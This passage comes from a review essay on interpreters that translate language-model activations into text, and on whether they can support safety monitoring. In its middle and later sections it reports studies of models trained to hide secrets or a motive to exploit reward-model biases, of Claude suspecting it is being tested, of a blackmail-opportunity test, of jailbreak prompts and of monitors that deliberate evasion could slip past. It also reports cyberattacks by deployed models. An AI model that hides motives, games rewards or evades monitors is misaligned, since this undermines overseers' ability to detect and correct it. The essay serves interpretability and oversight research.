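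Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained interpreters of this kind on more varied data. Each oracle starts as a copy of its target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

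h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). The oracle's later layers can then use the inserted activation through attention, just as they use words. Rescaling v allows one oracle to accept activations from different layers, but it also discards v's length, so a strong activation and a weak one in the same direction look identical.

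The training set has a million examples, of which about 64,000 come from LatentQA. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about texts that people had already labelled, such as whether a film review is positive. The other 600,000 need no labels, because the oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts the tokens just before or after it. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, another model with 8 billion parameters, took only about 10 hours on one graphics processor. The full mixture of data gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

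### Recovering a planted secret

The clearest tests use target models that conceal a fact researchers have planted in them. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that another team had trained to play the word game Taboo. Each version hints at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it.

The target model receives the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and gives a harmless reply. The program copies the activations for every prompt token from a layer halfway through the model and inserts them into the oracle with the question "What is the secret word in this text?" If the secret word is "moon", only the answer "moon" is correct.

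The oracle was right only 21 per cent of the time, but the best earlier method that used the model's internals was right 4 per cent of the time. The information about the secret word must have come from the activations, because the word isn't in the prompt and Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracle only on the original Gemma, which had no secret.

| What researchers planted | Oracle | Comparison |
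|---|---|---|
| Secret word (Gemma-2-9B) | 21% | 4% (best earlier internal method) |
| Encoded instruction (Llama-3.3-70B) | 59% | 52% (best earlier internal method) |
| Facts about invented people (three open models) | about 14% | about 5% (untrained copy of the model) |

In the second test, the target model had learned to decode and follow a hidden instruction without revealing it. For the third, the researchers trained each target on 500 short texts about each of 100 invented people, with facts such as a favourite food. They then took activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, though versions trained on less varied data did about as well.

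Asking the models directly often recovered much more than the oracle did. When the researchers asked the three open models about the invented people, more than 80 per cent of the answers were correct. The oracle may not account for all of the gap, because a model may retrieve a person's favourite food only when a question calls for it. The models' accuracy also depended on the format of the question, and they did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

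Karvonen and colleagues also used the oracle to look for a tendency planted by training. They trained models to give bad advice in one field, such as finance, and gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, on an unrelated request for a joke. An auditing program that used the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning for each case. A score of 2 means the program roughly identified the field without identifying that the advice was bad. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally outside that field.

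### Right answers for the wrong reason

An interpreter can answer correctly without revealing anything about how the target model processed the text. Suppose the target is given "I loved every minute of this film" and the interpreter is asked whether the review is positive. The interpreter could reconstruct the sentence from the target's activations and classify it independently. An auditor would learn nothing that reading the review wouldn't show, and the answer would be correct even if the target had never assessed the review's tone.

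Researchers call this text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduced the test with invented people to rule it out, since an interpreter can't work out an invented person's favourite food from their name alone. On the original version of that test, LatentQA interpreters did not do significantly better than chance. The broader training of activation oracles may encourage text inversion, because about 300,000 of the million training examples require the oracle to reconstruct the text that came before the activations.

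*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) criticizes the LatentQA data and the text-prediction task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, text that the target model wrote, and a stronger injected signal. These changes only partly solve the problems, and the largest gains would probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often guess when they have little information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar question-answering models and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10 per cent. For example, the researchers asked either why the assistant had given an answer or whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The second wording suggests an answer, which the interpreter can repeat without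 using the activations. In one case, the interpreter invented an explanation about users choosing a memorable brand name, although the conversation was about bypassing electronic locks. On one test, the models trained most on reconstructing text ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens.

It is also uncertain how well these interpreters work on unfamiliar material. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this among LatentQA's main limitations. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles generalised poorly when all the activations for the yes-or-no questions came from the same position in the text, so they varied the position. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt to identify the content of scientific papers with LatentQA, but the released code and trained model did not produce usable results. The researchers did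 not count this as evidence that trained interpreters fail on such material, because a broken copy of LatentQA would have given the same results.

### Sixteen concepts at a time

A question-answering interpreter receives the whole activation, and nothing in its answer shows which part it used. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the interpreter into an encoder, which turns each activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which has to answer from that list. The encoder works like the sparse autoencoder placed inside POYO+, keeping the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. It never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. The decoder is a copy of the target model with some added weights.

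For pretraining, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes the first two pieces. The encoder reads the activations from the middle piece, reducing 65,536 numbers to 256 active concepts, and the decoder predicts the third piece:

loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁, concepts)

where sₜ is token t of the third piece. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations, whereas this interpreter learns to predict what comes next. Huang and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder further on questions about what the target model assumes about its user, such as the user's job.

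The stated goal is to predict the target model's behaviour, but in pretraining the decoder learns to predict text from web pages, which the target model didn't write. Pretraining therefore rewards concepts that carry information about the text, whether or not the target model uses that information. A version trained to match the target model's own predictions did slightly worse.

One test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into producing instructions it would normally refuse to give. The decoder received activations from the prompt and had to report what the assistant was thinking about. When the harmful request was disguised as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50 per cent of the time, while every other method did so less than 30 per cent of the time. On another kind of jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's score, so the 16 concepts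 had left out much of the information it needed. All the methods' scores depended on how the question was worded. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings and kept the best one for each method and jailbreak, so every score is somewhat inflated.

In another test, users asked for a large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it had found the number, Llama usually made up a clever calculation. The decoder and a LatentQA interpreter revealed the hint much more often. However, every prompt contained the hint and the model always used it, so an interpreter that merely reported any hint in the prompt would have scored perfectly. To tell whether the interpreters detect that the model used the hint or only that the hint was present, researchers would need trials in which the model ignores it.

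Text inversion can't explain a third result. Huang and colleagues gave the target model only the message "Hi." and added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to its activations. Their decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target model did, even though the decoder had not been trained on altered activations.

The bottleneck also lets people check an answer against the active concepts. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. That description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the match would be more convincing if the concept were rarely active on harmless requests. The evidence is stronger for the decoder's explanation of why Llama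 ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates about 30 per cent of the time, and concepts related to dates were active in more than 90 per cent of cases. Earlier work supports this explanation, because it found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake.

The quality of the concepts improved with more pretraining data but levelled off at around 100 million tokens. At that point, ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active concepts did better.

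### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used ordinary language as the bottleneck. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared error:

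loss = |h − reconstruction(z)|²

The reconstructor learns from this error in the usual way. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, because word choices are discrete and can't be adjusted smoothly. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the last one more likely and the first less likely.

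This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on another Claude model's summaries of the text that had produced each activation. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its initial style. After training on the summaries, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. After full training, they explained 60 to 80 per cent, leaving unexplained variance that may include what an auditor is looking for.

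The team checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's own activation. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", although the edit worked only about half the time. In a second experiment, Claude's instructions indicated a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward"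 to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often. The second experiment is better evidence because the edit didn't contain the new answer, but the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

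### A model with a hidden motive

For a more demanding test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. The model's training had included invented documents about an Oxford paper listing 52 biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then questioned the model and had to find out why it behaved strangely.

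Agents that could read the natural language descriptions identified the underlying motive even without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same general data did not help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found a description that mentioned known biases of the scoring system. The descriptions did not help agents find more of the individual biases.

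The results call for caution, partly because the team revised the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which favours tools that provide such evidence. The results also depended heavily on the layer. Descriptions of a later layer named some of the biases but not the scoring system behind them.

A larger problem is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented Oxford paper. It might have mentioned the biases whenever an activation suggested a recipe. The Taboo experiment avoided this because the oracle came from a model without the secret. A useful control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned the biases, the information would come from the verbaliser and not the activations.

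Starting the interpreter from a copy of the model makes sense for extracting whatever information the model has stored, but it is less suitable for finding out which of it the model was using at a particular moment.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of responses showed suspicion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the tests more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But a verbaliser that merely recognised the style of a benchmark would give the same results. It is harder to dismiss the finding that, with the same prompts, adding a vector associated with being tested to Claude's activations raised the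 rate and subtracting it lowered the rate. A rate of 20 per cent still doesn't mean that Claude thinks there is a 20 per cent chance it is being tested.

### Invented details and a way to check

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text, and more training did not make these errors less frequent. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The loss helps explain such errors, because a wrong title may be nearly as useful to the reconstructor as the right one if it needs only the information that the passage is about Korean records.

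General themes were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference can't reliably identify a particular false statement. All these checks concern the text, which researchers can read, so they can't establish how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model is planning or believes.

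*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and Spiesberger, 2026) describes an interpreter whose output is easier to check. Given a direction in activation space, it writes text intended to activate that direction in the target model. The researchers trained it by running the text through the target and rewarding the interpreter according to the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the direction. On activations outside its training data, this interpreter did better than a natural language autoencoder, and its texts activated 89 per cent of held-out sparse-autoencoder features. But somebody still has to work out what the texts have in common, and knowing what activates a direction doesn't reveal what the model does with it.

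### A generative model of activations

Another approach does without descriptions during training. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to learn which activations normally occur. In the standard version of this method, the program takes a real activation h, mixes it with random noise ε, and trains the network to estimate the noise:

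loss = |ε − network(noisy h, noise level)|²

To remove noise well, the network has to learn which combinations of numbers are typical. It can then turn pure noise into a realistic activation in many small steps. Like a masked brain-recording model, it learns by restoring corrupted training data.

A generative model of activations can make interventions more realistic. Suppose the first two numbers in an activation are nearly always equal, and a researcher changes (1, 1) to (3, 1) to steer the target model's behaviour. The target model has never processed such a combination, so its response may be meaningless. The generative model could move the activation towards (2, 2), which keeps part of the change and restores the usual pattern. Researchers can also use the generative model's internal units as features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Both uses improved as the generative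 model grew and its loss fell. A high loss might also flag unusual activations, but this is so far only a suggestion.

The main version handles each token separately and covers only one layer, so it can't learn how an activation at one token affects the next, or how one layer produces another. It avoids invented descriptions only because it doesn't write any, and a person has to work out what its features mean.

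### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to mainly try to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

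Anthropic made this change partly because a complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, which often requires knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

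Translating activations into text, by contrast, is proving feasible, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitors for deployed models on such tools. But Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard, and the published results support that judgement. When a description suggested that Claude was treating a user as Russian, researchers could search the training data and confirm the cause. A monitor used as the main safeguard would have to be right even when nobody had time for such a search.

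A monitor that uses full descriptions has to sample tokens, because at 500 tokens per description, covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens of output. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and in some responses it openly stated that the situation looked like a test. Reading the responses revealed this suspicion more often than reading the descriptions of 50 sampled tokens did.

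## What the record on brain models implies for interpreters of AI models

A natural language autoencoder can rebuild most of an activation from a description that contains false statements. Brain-recording models have a similar gap, since they can predict activity well without having the right mechanism. The comparison suggests an argument about interpreters in general:

1. Researchers train interpreters to predict something accurately, such as the answer to a question, the next words of a text or the activation itself.
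2. In brain-recording models, accurate prediction left open which mechanism produces the activity.
3. The causes of that gap are also present when the target is an AI model.
4. So an interpreter's accuracy does not show that its account of the model is right.

None of the published training methods described in premise 1 rewards an interpreter for identifying what the target model did with the information in its activations. In The Transmitter, Gershman defends premise 2, arguing that models built purely for prediction cannot replace explanation. He also defends a general form of premise 3, that attempts to explain AI models will meet the same problems as attempts to explain brains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that, for many common questions about a network, even a record of its internal computations doesn't determine a single explanation. Neither work discusses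 activation-trained interpreters at any length, so the step from brain-recording models to these interpreters is an inference from their arguments, not a published result.

The test with hints about prime numbers shows how the inference could hold. Llama used every hint, so an interpreter that detected only whether a hint was present would have scored as well as one that detected whether Llama used it.

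Accuracy can be good evidence that an interpreter reads the activation, even though it is not proof. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the activations of words to complete analogies, in the style of "man is to king as woman is to queen". When the third word's activation never evoked the target word by itself, descriptions of the combined activation named the target 77 to 82 per cent of the time. The interpreters could not have copied the answer from the input words. But this is evidence about what an activation contains, not about what a model does with it, which is the subject of the argument.

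### What full access to a model changes

Premise 3 is the most doubtful, because an AI model is far easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every activation, read every weight, rerun a prompt with only one number changed, and generate almost unlimited data. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) collects optimistic statements about this access, including Lindsay and Bau's remark that artificial networks are "fully observable and perturbable".

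These advantages remove several causes of the gap in neuroscience. Das and Fiete's estimates of connections were biased, but interpreters of an AI model don't have to estimate its connections. Genkin and Engel's optimiser reliably found the true landscape once it had fresh data at every step. Recording both units was enough to distinguish networks 1 and 2, and in a language model every unit can be recorded.

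Researchers can also plant a trait in an AI model, so that they know the right answer. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five secret words. They then trained an activation oracle on each version and another on the original model. One might expect an oracle to be best at reading the model it was trained on. For the versions that gave clues and had been trained only on the word game, the opposite was true:

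| Oracle trained on | Named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

Linear probes could still detect the secret word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. These oracles may have failed because the word was present throughout their training activations, whatever the question, so mentioning it never helped them answer correctly. The oracles differed less on models trained to refuse all requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

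This experiment supports the objection to premise 3, because nobody could have measured the failure without a planted word. It also shows that researchers need such tests, since training on the model of interest had seemed a sensible way to improve an interpreter. But planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. Probes identified the word almost perfectly even when the model was answering unrelated requests, although Bersia and Gaintseva note that the probes may have recognised the particular trained copy of the model rather than the word. A motive acquired gradually in ordinary training might leave a fainter trace.

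Full access therefore makes premise 3 false if it means that every cause of the gap carries over, but two causes still do. First, training rewards an interpreter only for its output, whatever else researchers could measure. Second, several accounts of what a network's parts do can fit a complete record of the network.

### Good reconstructions with misleading words

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from a description. Let V be the verbaliser and R the reconstructor. Let σ be a rule that swaps words, such as "honest" and "deceptive", wherever they occur. Now apply σ to every description and undo it just before reconstruction:

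(R σ⁻¹)(σ V) = R V

The reconstruction and the score are unchanged, but a person who reads the description learns the opposite of the truth. The matrices T and T⁻¹ cancelled in the same way in networks 1 and 2, so the two networks had identical outputs.

A complete swap is unlikely in practice, because training usually starts from summaries in ordinary English. Denamganaï looked for smaller private conventions by giving one autoencoder's descriptions to another's reconstructor. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reconstructor picked out true accounts as well as the original did. For Gemma-3-12B it did worse on some tests, which suggests that the two halves of that autoencoder had developed some private conventions. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started training an autoencoder from implausible descriptions. It explained 68 per cent of the variance in the activations,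 compared with 70 per cent for a standard autoencoder. Only 0.7 per cent of its claims seemed plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the standard one's.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of a conversation, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A second language model tried to pick out the true account using only the autoencoder's description. Denamganaï scored the second model on a scale where 0 is its performance with a description of an unrelated conversation and 100 is perfect. It scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 when it had the transcript instead of the description. With an activation oracle's answers it scored 19, little better than with the autoencoder's descriptions.

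The descriptions were much more useful when the false accounts came from other conversations, with scores for Qwen ranging from 58 to 74. This fits the training objective, which rewards a description for resembling its own activation but not for ruling out a similar false account.

Errors about a conversation would matter less if the descriptions were reliable about the model's own processing, which readers can't determine from a transcript. Denamganaï tested this with multiple-choice questions that included a hint, and ran each question again without it to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could read the hint's causal role from the activations of both models, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. An overseer would want an interpreter to report this kind of fact, though these are fairly small models and larger autoencoders may do better.

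### Edits that work in the wrong place

Researchers often test an explanation of how a model works by editing the part the explanation identifies and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a case where this test gives a convincing but wrong result. They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, units that perform attention in parallel within each layer. They used a probe on each head to measure how well its activity separated true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 best heads.

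Shifting those heads towards the "true" direction made the model more truthful. The same kind of shift in 16 random heads had a much smaller effect, often too small to notice. At this point, there seemed to be strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads.

Wang and Veitch then used an optimiser to find the best edit at each set of heads. The best edit to the selected heads worked about as well as retraining the whole model, but so did the best edits to random heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, though none of these had scored well on the probe.

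Network 1 shows how this can happen. Its output is x₁ + x₂, so adding 1 to either unit raises the output by 1, whichever unit was producing the behaviour before. In a transformer, every head adds to the same residual stream, so an optimiser can often find a useful change at many heads. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already found that the places researchers identify as storing a fact need not be the best places to edit it.

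The same problem affects editing tests of interpreters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, Claude's rhyme changed about half the time. They based the edit on the description instead of using an optimiser to search for the desired output, so their result is better evidence than Wang and Veitch's optimised edits. A useful control would make an equally large edit at tokens where the description doesn't mention a rabbit. If the rhyme changed just as often, the experiment would show that researchers can steer the model, but not that the description was right about the model's plan.

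### Summaries that fail on new data

Gershman points out another illusion, in which researchers reduce a network's activity to a few dimensions that reproduce its behaviour on the training data but fail on data of a different kind. For example, if a network computes the absolute value of a number, the summary "it returns its input" is correct for every positive number, so testing more positive numbers won't reveal that the summary is wrong for negative ones.

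*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives a partial explanation. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that on its own produces the same output as the whole network, either for a known set of inputs or for every possible input. The paper proves that finding the second kind belongs to a harder class of search problem, so a practical method is likely to find circuits that match the network on the tested inputs but not on others.

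Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that even the easier search, for the smallest circuit sufficient for a single input, is NP-hard. This means that no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains hard even if an approximately smallest circuit is enough or the network's depth is limited. These proofs apply to networks whose neurons and weights are all visible, so full access doesn't make the problem easy.

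The number of experiments needed can also be a barrier. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* proves that, if a widely accepted conjecture holds, this number grows exponentially, as Gershman mentions, at least for the most complete kinds of understanding. Exact interventions that are easy to run only partly offset this growth. A computer could test all 523,776 pairs of attention heads in Alpaca-7B one by one, but no computer could test all of its roughly 6 × 10³⁴ sets of 16 heads.

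These are worst-case results for simple layered networks, and trained models may be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues also show that some less demanding questions can be answered efficiently. For example, a program can quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output for a given input, and one neuron whose removal breaks it, if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an automated method for finding circuits with provable guarantees. The limits therefore rule out a general method for finding the smallest circuits, but useful partial accounts are still possible.

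An interpreter avoids the search by learning from experience to guess an account. The guess may be right, but researchers can test it on only some of the inputs and some of the combinations of parts, so which tests they choose matters more than how many they run.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested so many places that some seemed to respond by chance, and correcting for the number of tests removed the result.

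*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings from AI research, in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing for the explanations to describe. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest cases.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation based on the texts that activated the feature most. They tested each explanation by having a language model use it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the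 feature.

The scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models. They fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word entered the network as new random numbers. This suggests that random networks score well because they still represent the same word by the same numbers each time. A feature can therefore respond to one word, and "responds to the word 'river'" is an accurate explanation that is easy to score.

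However, features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

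Some researchers now build this comparison into their methods. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks trained to solve differential equations. It runs the same analysis on five untrained networks and on networks trained on other equations, and accepts a result only if its score exceeds 95 per cent of the scores from those networks. Shuffling the data would have been too weak a control, because it destroys their smoothness and every smooth concept then passes.

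A similar control would suit activation-trained interpreters. Researchers could randomise a target model's weights, train a new interpreter on its activations, and compare that interpreter's answers with the original's. A random network probably preserves enough information about the words in a prompt for an interpreter to describe the topic. If the new interpreter answers a question as well as the original does, that question is a poor test of whether interpreters reveal what a model has learned.

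### Whether a monitor needs the right account

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that a safety monitor needs only reliable predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly favours treating explanations as useful if they support prediction and control. This argument holds when the developer can check the monitor's predictions against known outcomes, new cases resemble the ones checked, and the model stays the same. Under these conditions, a monitor that detects requests for malware could be valuable even if nobody knew which features it used.

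A monitor can become less accurate when the model it monitors changes. Suppose a monitor is meant to flag answers that came from a hint, but detects only that a hint is present. If the model uses 95 of every 100 hints, the monitor is right on 95 per cent of the prompts with hints. If further training makes the model ignore half of the hints, the monitor's accuracy on the same prompts falls to 50 per cent. The monitor would still flag the same prompts, so its output would not reveal the change.

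Retraining the interpreter on the new model may not solve the problem. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, the oracle trained on the original model still read the altered models well, while oracles trained on an altered model tended to miss that model's secret. This is encouraging for modest changes to a model, but it suggests that developers should keep the old interpreter alongside the new one and investigate cases where their outputs differ. Monitoring only the location where a probe finds a behaviour is also risky because changes in unrelated locations can alter the same behaviour, as Wang and Veitch point out.

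New situations cause a similar difficulty even when the model stays the same. The behaviour an overseer fears most, such as a deliberate attempt to evade control, may be too rare to provide many test cases. The developer then has to assume that a monitor validated on ordinary conversations or staged examples will also detect the real behaviour. Knowing that the monitor detects what the model actually uses would support this assumption much more strongly than its score on the earlier cases does.

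### The five tests applied to interpreters

Interpreters of AI models can adapt the five tests for brain-recording models. The checks in the last column are proposals based on the brain studies, not an established standard.

| Test | What brain-recording studies found | Matching check on an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | Spike decoders transferred to new days but mostly not to new behaviours | Use unfamiliar models and prompts, including cases where a trait and its usual cue come apart |
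| Match with anatomy | Learned response similarities predicted synapses, but weakly | Compare its account with weights and circuits that it never received |
| Internal processing | Models with nearly equal scores contained different information | Check that the concept it names appears at the layer and token where the model computes it |
| Interventions | The network that fitted ordinary activity best was worse at predicting the effects of silencing | Change the named concept and compare the effect with that of equally large edits elsewhere |
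| Short account | Sentences described single neurons, but researchers tested them on a model | See whether people with the description predict the model's behaviour better than people with only the transcript |

Full access makes the second and fourth checks much easier for AI models than for brains. But the interpreter is itself a trained network. Posner and colleagues object that taking apart a scientific model explains the model and not the world. Likewise, taking apart an interpreter would explain the interpreter, so each check has to compare the interpreter's account with the target model.

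*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps make the checks more precise. It compares the history of neuroscience with that of interpretability and separates several questions that researchers often treat as one. One is whether a network uses the information that a probe can read from it. Researchers can decode a picture's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the picture.

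An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. When experimenters suddenly silenced one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song broke down. After permanent damage to the same region, the song recovered. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other circuits, so its immediate effect was misleading about the region's function. The opposite error can occur with language models, because later layers sometimes compensate when researchers remove an attention head, which makes the head seem less important than it was.

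Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs and deriving specific predictions from it, including what should stay the same. For example, if an interpreter's description is "the model expects a reward for even numbers", turning the reward into a penalty should reverse the model's preference for even numbers and leave unrelated answers unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this reversal in their experiment with Claude, though not reliably.

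They also ask which findings stay the same across networks and training runs. Separately trained sparse autoencoders often learn different individual features, but the groups of directions those features cover are more reproducible. Comparing several interpreters of the same model could show which parts of a description are stable. Those parts could still be wrong, since interpreters trained the same way can make the same mistake.

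Finding out how parts relate may require intervening on several at once. In mice, activity on both sides of a frontal motor area prepares the next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Only the comparison showed that each side could restore the other. If a description places a model's planned rhyme at a line break, researchers could erase the plan there, at a second place where a probe finds it, and at both places together. If the rhyme changed only when both were erased, the description would be right about the plan but would have identified only one of its two copies.
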